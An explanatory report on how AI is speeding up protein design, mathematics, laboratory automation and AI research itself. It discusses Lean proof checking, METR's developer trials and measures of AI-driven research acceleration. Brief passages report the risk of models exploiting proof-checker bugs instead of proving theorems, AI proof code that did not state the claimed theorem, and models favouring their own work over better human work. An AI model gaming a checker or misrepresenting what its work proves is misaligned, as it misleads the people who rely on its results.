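Ifeng's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 protein design preprint* (2026) gives the results of this test and of a second round, in which the model redesigned parts of existing antibodies:

| Laboratory test | Tested | Bound | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 | 10.9% |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 | 70% |
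| Redesigned fragments of five antibody drugs | 272 | 179 | 66% |

Starting from an antibody that already works is clearly easier. Among the new proteins, success varied widely by target. Oaoage's *OpenAI designs proteins with GPT-6* (2026) reports that 18 of the 35 hits were for a single target and only one was for the hardest. If the designs were spread evenly over the five targets, the hit rate ranged from about 28% to under 2%.

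A hit rate of 11% is lower than the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, though the comparison is loose because that paper used other targets. For most purposes 11% is good enough, because a binding test is quick and testing 26 designs at that rate gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds. Bayer and Onyx had to screen about 200,000 compounds in the search that led to sorafenib, though those were ordinary chemicals, not proteins designed for the purpose.

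Anthropic had carried out a similar exercise in August, described in *Claude accelerates protein design*. It gave Claude 48 hours and up to 12,500 hours of computing on specialised chips, equivalent to about 260 chips running without a break. Claude chose existing protein-design programs and ran them on the chips. Adaptyv Bio, which tested the proteins, concluded that Claude was at least as good as an expert at using those programs, which are notoriously awkward to set up. It also wrote that AI can't yet solve all diseases.

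Binding to its target is an early step in turning a protein into a drug. The protein must also avoid binding to other proteins, stay stable in the body, have the desired effect on cells and do no harm. OpenAI's tests did not cover these requirements. The drug must then go through clinical trials, which faster design does not shorten.

### Hypotheses in hours

Other agents help choose experiments. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses and experiments, and Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, identified a candidate treatment for dry macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that both finished in hours reading and analysis that would take a team weeks or months. FutureHouse's head, Sam Rodriques, expects such systems to speed up science massively, but Blekhman does not expect this yet. The survey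 by Codreanu and colleagues gives Blekhman's position some support, since so many laboratories already have more hypotheses than they can test.

Agents also make mistakes on simple tasks. Anthropic describes a test in which several agents fetched genetic sequences from a virus database. Even the strongest models were not accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Their accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the researchers gave them a small conventional program that retrieves the data by fixed rules. Writing such a program takes little time, so this obstacle was much easier to remove than the shortage of experiments.

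### Robots in the laboratory

Automated laboratories try to remove that shortage. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix and grind powders, bake them in furnaces and identify the products by X-ray diffraction. An AI agent reads the results and proposes the next recipes. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that the laboratory now completes this cycle about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Robots can work 168 hours a week to a person's 40, which accounts for a factor of about four. The rest presumably comes from handling many samples at once and shorter pauses between experiments.

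People still choose the questions, improve the machines and interpret the results. If making and testing samples took 60% of a project's time, doing that part a hundred times faster would make the whole project only about 2.5 times as fast. The robots also need human help. When a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix it from home.

The A-Lab is also an example of checking falling behind automated production. In 2023 its team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. Other scientists, working at the usual speed, had to find out what the robots had made. They questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction.

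James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds AI systems for research, told Hall that robots can so far automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Existing automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive. Robots have made the most progress with powders and liquids, but some of the longest waits in medicine are for results from animals and patients.

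## AI in mathematics and theoretical computer science

In July 2025, AI models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, earning a gold-medal score. In May 2026, a model settled a research question that had been open for 80 years. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. The telescope and CRISPR did not lead to as many important results as quickly.

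| Date | Result | Problem posed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | for the contest |
| May 2026 | Counterexample to the unit distance conjecture | 1946 |
| By July 2026 | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | 1939 |
| September 2026 | Proof that the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down | 2000, as a prize problem |
| 6 October 2026 | Proof of the Unique Games Conjecture | 2002 |
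| October 2026 | Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | 1999 |
| 20 November 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 1859 |
| 23 November 2026 | Proofs that VP differs from VNP | 1979 |

The Unique Games Conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. VP versus VNP is an algebraic relative of P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

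The length of the lag depends on when one considers the tool to have first worked. The unit distance result, the first major finding, came ten months after the gold medals, 22 months after Google DeepMind's silver-medal result at the 2024 Olympiad, and three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT. The gold medals are a reasonable starting point, but pupils have to solve Olympiad problems in a few hours, so a good score didn't guarantee that a model could do research.

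In the spring of 2025, the gains from AI in research were still small. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have reached any one of these results in a few months.

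Experts did not foresee how fast this would change. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, the complexity theorist Bill Gasarch (2026) admits that in January 2026 he expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in 10 to 20 years. OpenAI released one that October, among 372 results.

### Points one unit apart

One problem in geometry is to find how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 by 100 points, with neighbours one unit apart, has 19,800 such pairs. If the grid shrinks until points five steps apart are one unit apart, it has 56,248. The number rises because two points can be five steps apart along a row or column, or three steps apart one way and four the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². Larger grids allow distances that occur in still more directions, so the number of pairs per point keeps growing, though extremely slowly.

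In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that, for any positive δ, n points in the plane form fewer than n^(1 + δ) pairs exactly one unit apart once n is large enough. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had found arrangements of points that exceed this limit for some fixed δ.

OpenAI's model found the counterexample by itself, using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. People had posed the problem, and OpenAI showed the result to several mathematicians before announcing it. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

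### The Riemann hypothesis

Near a large number x, roughly one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln x for every number up to a billion predicts about 50,849,000 primes. The true count is 50,847,534, about 1,700 fewer. The Riemann hypothesis implies that, for every n, the error in the predicted number of primes up to n is at most √n times a slowly growing factor. For a billion, √n is about 31,600.

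The hypothesis is usually stated as the claim that all zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on one line. In August 2026 an employee at Anthropic asked Claude to prove it. Claude failed, but it raised the share of zeros proved to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). By October, AI had proved that no nontrivial zero is more than 3/8 away from the line, which limits the error to about n^(7/8). For n = 10^40 the limit is about 10^35, compared with about 10^20 under the full hypothesis.

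Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the full proof on 20 November. In his statement, he dates the first step to 6 October, 45 days earlier. The proof builds on an argument that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler, related problem. A polynomial of degree d that is zero at N points, with multiplicity M at each, must satisfy N × M ≤ d. For example, (x − 1)³(x − 2)³ has degree 6 and two zeros of multiplicity 3. Building a polynomial of low degree that has a zero of high multiplicity at every point to be counted therefore limits how many points there can be.

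Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity. Alpöge had noticed two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem, where an operation called a theta lift could stand in for one degree of multiplicity. Claude did most of the work that followed. It suggested chaining about √X theta lifts to handle the numbers up to X, and supplied much of the technical argument. Alpöge supplied the strategy, which he had been preparing for since he was a student, but he admits that he was out of his depth in some of the mathematics.

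By contrast, most of OpenAI's October results needed only a single prompt, according to a Quanta report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

### Checking 17 million lines in a day

Claude's written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge considered it unreadable and didn't publish it. He instead released 17 million lines of Lean code, probably more than people had ever written in that language, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

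Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments. The user writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. Lean translates the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms or earlier results.

Within a day, volunteers had checked the Riemann proof in four ways, described in Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

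1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it, because it was part of Mathlib, Lean's library of formal mathematics.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same proof file.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent programs compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

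The fourth check matters more now that AI writes proofs, because a model might exploit a bug in the kernel instead of proving the theorem. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models contributed to a spike in kernel bugs found in 2026. He had not seen a model exploit one unless someone had asked it to. In response to the spike, he built a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, and the volunteers used it on the Riemann proof.

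The third check also catches problems. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) counts 722 papers in OpenAI's October release, about 45% of them with Lean code. (Xena is the blog of Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London.) According to a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the code did not state the paper's main theorem in about 38 of the 290 cases Buzzard looked at. One paper settles a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. OpenAI has retracted three papers, none with Lean code, because of a sign error.

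A human-written proof shows how long checking took before AI. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

### Why the lag was short

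Automatic checking makes it worthwhile to attempt a proof many times. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 is right. Referees who catch 99% of the wrong proofs would still pass about ten of them for every right one. A checker that rejects every wrong proof leaves only the right one, so a company can run thousands of attempts at once and discard the failures. If the attempts are independent, 3,000 of them give a 95% chance of at least one success. The checker is equivalent to an early test with almost perfect predictive validity in Scannell and Bosley's model of drug screening.

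A counterexample can be even easier to check. The Jacobian conjecture was that if a map moves points according to polynomial formulas, and a certain determinant calculated from its derivatives is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map can undo it. A single map with such a determinant that sends two different points to the same place is enough to disprove the conjecture. Finding such a map is very hard, but checking it takes only ordinary algebra.

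Mathematics also has no slow physical step. In the formula for overall speedup, p, the share of the work that a tool speeds up, can therefore come close to 1, whereas clinical trials limit the speedup in drug development. Most of the complementary inventions already existed. Mathematicians had written down their arguments for centuries, and volunteers had spent nearly a decade building Mathlib.

### From four colours to Fermat

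Computer proof started slowly. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Their proof used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases, far too many to check by hand, and some mathematicians doubted the result. Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof in 2005, 29 years later.

Thomas Hales had a similar experience with the Kepler conjecture, the claim that the usual way of stacking oranges is the densest way to pack spheres. He announced a proof in 1998. After years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain it was right. Hales then organised a formal proof, which took until 2014. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) includes both theorems in its list of formal proofs.

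Each such project needed people to spell out steps that a textbook would skip, usually after building up the background theory. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked for a formal check of one of his theorems. The work took 19 months, and Johan Commelin, who led it, had thought it might take a year or more, according to Quanta Magazine (2021).

In September 2026 Anthropic released a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI agents had written in 11 days. Andrew Wiles published the original proof in 1995. Buzzard had been working on a formal version, and in Xena's *FLT* (2026) he congratulates Anthropic on finishing first. The theorem was the last one left on a 20-year-old list of 100 for mathematicians to formalise.

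These 11 days are not comparable to the ten months before the unit distance result, because the agents were translating a known argument and had a detailed exposition from 1995 to follow. But the same skill reduces the work of verifying new results. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model check their own papers.

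### Understanding, teaching, use and credit

AI has produced proofs faster than people can understand them. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found OpenAI's proof impossible to read without AI help. In text messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she complained that its claims were scattered over the whole paper and that it had irrelevant citations, but she also thought there was a lot to learn from it. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, expects mathematicians to need years to work out the ideas in the Riemann proof (*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

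Some AI proofs are less opaque. On the day of the Riemann announcement, the Fields medallist Terence Tao ranked three new results by how "digested" they were, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026). He put first a proof about an idealised fluid, which its human authors had written up readably with heavy help from AI. Second was a stronger Navier-Stokes result, which had a clear strategy but a paper that needed more work. The Riemann proof came last. AI can also help explain proofs. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one.

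Nobody has measured AI's effect on teaching in these fields. Supervisors often give students problems to develop their skills, and students have less reason to struggle with a problem that a model can solve.

Some of the results have little practical use so far. OpenAI's release includes a faster way to multiply whole numbers, which breaks a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. Its running time is about n × (log n)^0.9999999999999, down from n × log n. For numbers a billion binary digits long, that would save less than one part in a trillion, even if the new method had no other overhead. A few days before OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, Tao (2026) wrote that he expected an answer to change little in weather prediction, because engineers already know how well their fluid simulations work. He valued the problem as a source of new methods, and feared that a proof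 generated mainly by AI would spoil it for that purpose.

Assigning credit has become harder. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the origins of OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof circulated among mathematicians before the company announced it, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. A month later, three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone because they had heard that an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was coming, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). Companies can also be slow to explain their methods. Google DeepMind published the details of its 2024 Olympiad result in a journal more than a year after announcing it.

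### The Fields medallists' statement

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields. They object to companies using famous problems as benchmarks, because mathematicians value a solution mainly as a sign of new insight. Mathematicians normally spend years discussing and simplifying a new proof until students can learn it from a textbook. The medallists argue that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy fertile ground for new ideas, and that rushed announcements leave no time to isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work. More than 7,000 people signed the statement within a week.

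Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that these objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has changed before, for example with computer-assisted proofs. Some human proofs run to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Nguyen works for a company that sells AI, but Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, also declined to sign and published his reasons.

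Another argument for counting solved problems as output is that other results depend on them. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those theorems now hold without the assumption, whether or not anyone understands the 17 million lines. But Aaronson points out that the weaker result from October already had most of the consequences for number theory, so the final step added less than its fame suggests.

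The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what happens after AI solves a problem. If AI proofs lead people to new methods, the medallists' fear is exaggerated. The unit distance result, which people improved within weeks, supports Nguyen. The Unique Games proof currently supports the medallists, though by early December people had had only two months to study it.

### Other fields with a cheap test

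*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. The search for faster algorithms belongs with mathematics. So does some code-breaking, because trying a key shows whether it decrypts the message. Weather forecasting comes close, because new models can be tested against decades of recorded weather. Software is a mixed case because tests can run in seconds but may not cover what users need.

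In theoretical physics, a computer can check whether a prediction follows from a theory, but only an experiment or observation can show whether the theory describes the world. Computers cannot check the answers to most questions in chemistry, biology and medicine, and laboratories in those fields already have more hypotheses than they can test.

Even in mathematics, quick automated checking works only once someone has stated the problem precisely. Lean can't check whether a definition is useful or a question is worth asking. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to put mathematics into Lean, but warn that rushed, poor work could cause lasting damage.

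## AI systems used in AI research

Ideas in AI research are easier to check than ideas in medicine but harder to check than ideas in mathematics. Researchers can train a small model in hours to see whether a change helps, but the same change may not help a large model, and testing that takes a great deal of computing. Forecasts of the fastest progress depend on this field because a better AI model may help to build the next one.

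Most of the evidence measures how quickly people and AI agents finish particular tasks, and much less measures how quickly the models themselves improve.

### Developers who felt faster and were slower

METR, a California non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known experiment on AI coding tools in the first half of 2025. It recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. They listed 246 tasks that their projects needed, such as fixing bugs, and the tasks took about two hours each on average. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude models. Because every programmer worked both with and without AI, differences in skill between people could not explain the result.

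Programmers in one experiment expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%. The jobs done with AI actually took 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 39%.

The programmers METR studied knew their own code extremely well, so the tools had less to add. The programmers discarded more than half of what the AI wrote. METR warned against applying the result to other programmers or later tools.

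A larger trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 jobs. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial finished 18% faster with AI, and the 47 newcomers finished 4% faster, though both estimates are consistent with no effect. METR (2026) considered the data unreliable and set out to change the design. Between 30 and 50% of the developers had held back some jobs because they didn't want to do them without AI, which can hide a real saving. For example, if AI halved the time for half of all jobs and did nothing for the rest, the true saving would be 25%, but the trial would measure none if developers withheld the jobs that AI speeds up.

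The gap between how much the developers thought AI sped them up and its measured effect weakens any survey of AI's benefits. METR raised this problem in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's evidence about risks from automated research. METR thought the staff survey included in that evidence showed little, partly because the sample was small and partly because people judge their own speedup poorly.

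### Half of a morning's work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports how often the company's agents succeed at tasks its researchers give them, including tasks that would take a person two to four hours. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the agents completed an estimated 46% of these two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

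The agents' success varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for inference code, the software that serves a finished model to its users. These differences make the trend harder to interpret, because OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they delegated. If a quarter of the tasks were monitoring and the rest inference code, the overall rate would be 38.5%. With the shares reversed, it would be 65.5%, even though no agent had improved. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the rise from 23% to 46% comes from better agents and how much from people learning what to delegate.

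The agents spread through the company within months. OpenAI says in an earlier report under the same title that its median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and by October $2,400. Agents were then running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Running time is a poor measure of results, though. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed between February and July needed at least one human intervention.

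OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken literally, this means six people with agents would do as much as ten without them, or 1.67 times as much work per person. But the question was hypothetical, and respondents had to judge their own productivity, which METR's programmers got wrong. In interviews, researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

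### Choosing the next experiment

AI researchers must choose which experiments to run as well as write code, and each experiment uses expensive chips. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested skill at choosing experiments separately from coding. They wrote eight problems typical of AI development, none of which has a solution online. A sample problem that they published but left out of the test provides about 5 billion tokens (pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages. The task is to pick the 500 million tokens from which a small language model will learn best.

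In each attempt, one AI model, the Researcher, proposes experiments and interprets the results. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip, with 40 hours of chip time per attempt. This agent isn't told whether its instructions come from a model or a person. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, who worked with the same coding agent and the same 40 hours of chip time. The best human attempt at each problem served as the standard for that problem.

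The main score is the compute multiplier, the chip time a human expert needs to reach a given result divided by the chip time the model needs. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, scored 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would match the expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. An average attempt cost $282, against $9,123 for a human expert, most of it salary. Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier had doubled every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

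The scores at the end of the 40 hours show no such acceleration. Relative to the expert's result, they doubled about every 14.6 months throughout 2023 to 2026. New models therefore catch up with the expert much sooner, but their final lead is growing no faster than before.

The models also got a quick and reliable score after each experiment that showed whether they were getting closer, which real research rarely offers. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The scoring method had not been hidden from the human experts, so 0.54 understates the model, and with only four problems the drop could be due to chance. The models were also careless about noise. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an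 experiment with a different random seed.

None of the 540 official AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined published methods. None of the human submissions contained a new component either, and 72% of them also combined published methods. Forty hours on one chip probably gives people and models little reason to invent anything.

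TasteVal starts from a fixed problem, so it doesn't measure which problems a model would choose. Two other tests suggest that models are weaker at choosing. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the task is to pick the better proposal in each pair. Human researchers agreed with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time and models about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. For *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on the specific approaches. Both tests treat human opinions or choices as the right answer, so a good idea that people overlooked would count against a model.

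### An institute's own work

In early 2026 a researcher at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gave AI agents three pieces of the institute's work, and they failed all three. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, expanded the trial to a set of the staff's regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they would expect from a colleague. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

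Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test in November with six models, and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did meet the contractor standard at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and struggled to identify the main finding. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

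A score of 82% doesn't mean that Fable 5.2 can replace 82% of an employee, because someone has to find which parts of its work are missing or wrong, and that may take nearly as long as doing the task. Epoch studies the AI industry and doesn't build frontier models, so its tasks are only a partial guide to work inside a laboratory such as OpenAI.

### When computing is the bottleneck

If agents made research labour almost free, AI laboratories would still have a limited number of chips for experiments. In September OpenAI wrote that computing already limits progress and may matter more as other obstacles shrink. Its data show that researchers compete heavily for chips. In August the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and computing for one kind of experiment on them fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved other experiments onto the freed chips, which offset about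 85% of the drop.

Economists describe such limits with a production function, which gives output Y for any combination of inputs. A common form is

Y = (a L^r + (1 − a) K^r)^(1/r)

Here L is research labour, by people or agents, K is computing for experiments, and a is the weight given to labour. r measures how easily one input can replace the other. At r = 1 they are interchangeable. As r falls far below zero, more of one becomes useless without more of the other.

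Suppose that a is 0.5, and that L and K are both 1, so output is also 1. Agents then raise labour to 10 and the chips stay the same. The gain in output depends on r:

| r | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Far below −1 | close to 1 | close to 1 |
| −1 | 1.82 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 2.77 | 32 |
| Near 0 | 3.16 | no limit |
| 0.6 | 4.6 | no limit |
| 1 | 5.5 | no limit |

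At r = −1 the equation is the overall speedup formula with half the work accelerated, so it gives the same 1.82 and ceiling of 2. At r = −0.2, tenfold labour gives a modest gain, but the ceiling is 16 times as high as at r = −1. A small change in r therefore has little effect on the next year's progress but a large effect on what a very large workforce of agents could eventually do.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate r in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that decade. If companies bought so much more computing that its share of their spending rose, then computing and researchers substitute for each other, whereas a falling share means they don't. Counting all research computing, Whitfill and Wu found that the two were good substitutes,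 with r at about 0.6.

They then measured computing as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. If research computing and the computing needed for the largest models both grow tenfold, that number stays the same. Measured this way, computing and labour had to be used in nearly fixed proportions, so ten times the labour with no more computing would add almost nothing to output.

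So the estimate depends on whether a small experiment teaches researchers enough about a large model. Data from four companies over ten years can't settle that, and the companies' spending on chips may have followed investors' enthusiasm more than prices. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argued in 2025 that r is probably only slightly below zero. One of his reasons is that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. That is true for experiments of a fixed size, but not if the size needed for a useful experiment keeps growing.

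Choosing better experiments also loosens the limit. TasteVal's multiplier applies to K, because a researcher who needs 2.3 times less chip time effectively has 2.3 times as many chips. With r = −1 and ten times the labour, raising K from 1 to 2.3 increases output from 1.82 to 3.74. To achieve that, agents would have to direct all of the experiments and outperform the experts by as much on large training runs as they did on a single chip.

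### Faster tasks and faster progress

A laboratory can finish many tasks faster without its models improving faster. Thomas Kwa of METR made this argument about code in a LessWrong post. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, even instant coding can at most double the number of projects they complete. If their code output more than doubles, they must be writing code they wouldn't have thought worthwhile before, and each extra line adds less.

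Anthropic measures delegation differently, by the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. According to The Rundown AI, this share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The company weights tasks by the time they would take a human, and Claude supplies some of the ratings. Under the overall speedup formula, doing 26% of the work instantly would make the whole only 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, or smaller if the remaining work is the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish this share, along with how they divide their computing power and how well they oversee their agents.

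The best estimate of progress in the models themselves comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. They compared the score's growth rate since October 2025 with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

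The score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

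METR said that growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused four fifths of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, though this figure comes from applying a guess to an uncertain estimate. There was no control group, and METR thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

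Readers can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the company's public and private statements. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, given an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but a reader of the public version would have expected something well short of 2. In a separate review, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

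The index is an imperfect measure of output because it covers well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models now get close to full marks on many of its benchmarks. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of ordinary text. Researchers often convert it to perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of 7.4, as if the model were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. Anthropic and OpenAI have now published their loss curves. Loss is hard to inflate by practising for particular tests, but it leaves out everything a model learns later in training, when reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write code.

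### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Progress that is twice as fast need not keep accelerating. Each improvement in the models has to speed up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of the next one. In *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), which Jaffe and Sherburn summarise, Tom Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, calculated that each point on the Epoch index must raise effective research effort by about 17% for progress to keep accelerating without more chips. They estimated an actual increase of only about 9%, based on the speedups that laboratories reported.

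Their calculation left out improvements in choosing experiments. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point rise in the index since December 2025, an increase of about 16% per point. Jaffe and Sherburn added this to the model and found that progress could sustain itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the remaining uncertain number, the return to better researchers.

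This result assumes that agents direct every experiment and that no research money goes to people. If a third of the spending went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. It also assumes that judgement improves as quickly in large training runs as it did in 40 hours on one chip.

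## What the cases have in common, and whether lags have shortened

The table gives the lag from each tool's first working version to the later milestones. A dash means the milestone has no usable date, and "none yet" means the tool has not reached it.

| Tool and first working version | First major finding | Wide use | Rise in field output | Practical product | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
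| Telescope, 1608 | 17 months | – | – | – | measuring tiny angles |
| Light microscope, about 1625 | 40 years | disputed | – | – | stains, cultures, better lenses |
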